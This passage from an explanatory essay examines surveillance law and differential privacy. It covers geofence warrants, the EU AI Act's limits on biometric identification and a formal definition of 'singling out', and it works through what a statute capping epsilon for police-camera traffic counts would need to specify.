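The Court also left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled against the warrant because Google and the police narrowed the list without a judge's supervision. Chatrie will probably not benefit from the ruling, because courts generally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant later proves defective.

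In July 2025, Google moved the location records from its servers to users' phones, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for them. This move limits what police can get from Google whatever the lower court decides, although many other apps still collect locations.

Other kinds of data have less protection. The lawyer William Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's highest court found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. *Chatrie* concerned data that police had demanded from a company, so its effect on data that agencies buy is uncertain.

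The law is also unsettled on how officials may search data they already hold, which is where AI makes the greatest difference. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant before officials searched messages collected under Section 702 for information about Americans failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 vote. That December, a federal judge in New York held that such searches had violated the Fourth Amendment in one man's case, but she let prosecutors keep the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

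### European limits

The European Union's AI Act regulates some uses of surveillance directly. Since February 2025 it has barred police from real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as scanning a crowd for faces on a watchlist, with exceptions for:

- finding missing people and victims of certain crimes;
- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life;
- locating suspects in serious crimes.

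A national law must allow the use, and a judge or an independent authority must approve it, normally in advance. A court can apply these rules without mathematics by asking whether the police scanned the crowd and whether they had approval. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also treats searches of recorded footage less strictly than live scanning, and sets no numerical limit on what the police may learn about bystanders.

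European data protection law comes closer to a formal guarantee. It does not apply to anonymous information, and one test of anonymity is whether somebody could use the information to single a person out. The test appears in both the general law and the separate directive on police data, but neither defines "singling out" precisely.

Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim proposed a mathematical definition of singling out in 2020. An attacker singles someone out by giving a description that fits exactly one person in the dataset and is so specific that it would almost never fit anyone there by chance. The second condition is needed because a less specific description can easily fit exactly one person by luck. In a dataset of 365 people, an attacker who has seen none of the algorithm's output can say "the person born on 15 April", and exactly one person will fit about 37% of the time. An algorithm prevents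 singling out if its output hardly helps an attacker produce a description that meets both conditions.

"Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out" proves that differential privacy prevents singling out, as the paper defines it mathematically. It also proves that k-anonymity, a common form of coarsening that makes each record look the same as at least k − 1 others, can fail to do so. This contradicts the 2014 advice of European data protection authorities, who had concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out.

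The definition would not give a court a number to enforce, because in a large enough dataset any fixed ε passes, even one too high to offer much protection. Cohen and Nissim also regard their test as a minimum that a method should have to pass to count as anonymous, and a method that passes may still fall short of the law in other ways.

### What a binding statute would have to fix

No law appears to require a police, immigration or intelligence agency to meet a differential privacy guarantee. In the United States, the Department of Commerce's 2026 order forbids noise in new census statistics. In 2024, Khanna and colleagues were still urging lawmakers, regulators and security officers to agree on how the government should evaluate and accept such systems.

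Legislatures set similar cumulative limits. An adult who works with radiation in the United States may generally receive at most 50 millisieverts a year, and an employer must count doses from other jobs. But no instrument can measure ε from a published table the way a badge on a worker's coat measures radiation. A privacy statute would therefore have to regulate the whole process that produces the published table. The accompanying table lists what the statute would need to specify, with possible rules for a city that wants traffic counts from police cameras.

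| What the law must fix | What an agency could do if the law left it open | Possible rule for traffic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Publish exact figures from a copy | All figures derived from the cameras, including from copies |
| Unit of privacy | Protect only one appearance at a time | One vehicle for one year, with up to 20 appearances a day |
| Total ε and period | Start a new budget every day | ε = 1 a year for all releases by all bodies together |
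| Who may change it | Raise ε by internal order | The city council, by public vote, and only for future data |
| Who holds the raw data | Let other departments search it | The police, who delete footage after seven days and need a warrant to search it for a vehicle |
| Auditor | Inspect itself | An independent body that can test the software and see all releases |
| Remedy | Admit the error and carry on | The auditor can halt releases, and officials who evade the limit face penalties |

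The remedy is especially hard to design. A driver cannot tell from a traffic count that the city used too little noise, and the breach may have harmed nobody. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people must show concrete harm to sue in federal court, even if the defendant broke a statute. Private lawsuits are therefore a weak way to enforce ε. An auditor who can stop the next release is more dependable, although nobody can take back figures that are already public.

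### Traffic counts from police cameras

Suppose the city has cameras at 200 junctions, and its transport department wants to know how many vehicles pass each one on an average working day. Near and Darais warn in the draft that the unit of privacy for video can be difficult or impossible to define, because it is often unclear whose data a recording contains. Counting everything one driver does would require the system to recognise her car at each junction, which is the tracking the law should prevent.

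Privid avoids this problem. It doesn't identify any vehicle, and adds enough noise to hide one that appears up to 20 times a day. The table shows the typical error at each junction if the city divides a yearly ε of 1 equally among its releases. The calculation assumes Laplace noise, simple addition and 250 working days.

| What the city publishes | Typical error | Main road (20,000 vehicles a day) | Side street (300 vehicles a day) |
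|---|---|---|---|
| A count for every working day | 7,100 | 35% | Over 2,000% |
| An average for each quarter | 113 | 0.6% | 38% |
| One average for the year | 28 | 0.1% | 9% |

Tighter accounting could reduce the error in the daily counts to about 1,700, which is still more than 8% on the main road. The limit would therefore constrain the department by pushing it towards quarterly or yearly averages, which are good enough for deciding where to put a cycle lane but not for managing a traffic jam as it happens.

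The headline figure overstates the protection some people would get. A delivery van that passes cameras 60 times a day has a yearly ε of 3. An ordinary driver's total could reach 10 after ten years, so the council might also want a limit for the life of the scheme.

The noise protects very little on the main road, because an exact quarterly average of 20,000 vehicles would expose hardly anyone. It matters more at the entrance to a lane with three houses, where exact averages could show that one family had gone away. A simpler rule against publishing figures for quiet roads would remove most of that risk, and a judge could easily check whether the city had obeyed it.

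The footage poses the greater danger, because under the seven-day rule the police could look up where any car had been during the past week. Only the warrant requirement would stop them, since the ε applies only to the counts. The Fourth Amendment may not require a warrant, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1983 that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in her movements. Later cases have narrowed that rule. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that Baltimore's police had carried out a search by using aerial photographs to follow people's movements across the city over several weeks. It is uncertain how these cases apply to a network of street cameras, so the statute should require a warrant explicitly.

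### Comparison with plainer rules

Near and Darais write that the strongest possible approach to privacy is not to collect data. The transport department could follow that advice by counting vehicles with wire loops buried in the road, which detect vehicles without photographing them. The police would then have no additional footage.

| Rule | What it limits | How an outsider could discover a breach |
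|---|---|---|
| Ban on collection | Whether the records exist | By finding a camera or a database |
| Deletion deadline | How far back officials can search | By finding a record that is too old |
| Warrant | Searches for particular people | By asking for the court order, if the search comes to light |
| Numerical limit | What all the published statistics together reveal about one person | By testing the software and adding up every release |

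Each of the first three rules addresses a danger that ε does not limit, and courts already know how to apply them. Agencies can evade these rules too, for example by secretly keeping a copy of footage they were supposed to delete. But if an inspector finds that copy, any judge can understand that it proves a breach, whereas proving that an agency added too little noise requires an expert witness.

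A numerical limit is most useful when the government has a good reason to keep records and publish statistics from them. Banning collection would end the census, and deleting the records would not withdraw figures that are already public. Warrants do not normally apply to published counts, because a count names nobody. Yet enough exact counts about the same people can reveal individual records. A cap on the total ε directly limits this cumulative disclosure, even against methods of analysis not yet invented.

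A numerical limit can also restrict officials who need totals but not names, as long as the police cannot lawfully send them the footage.
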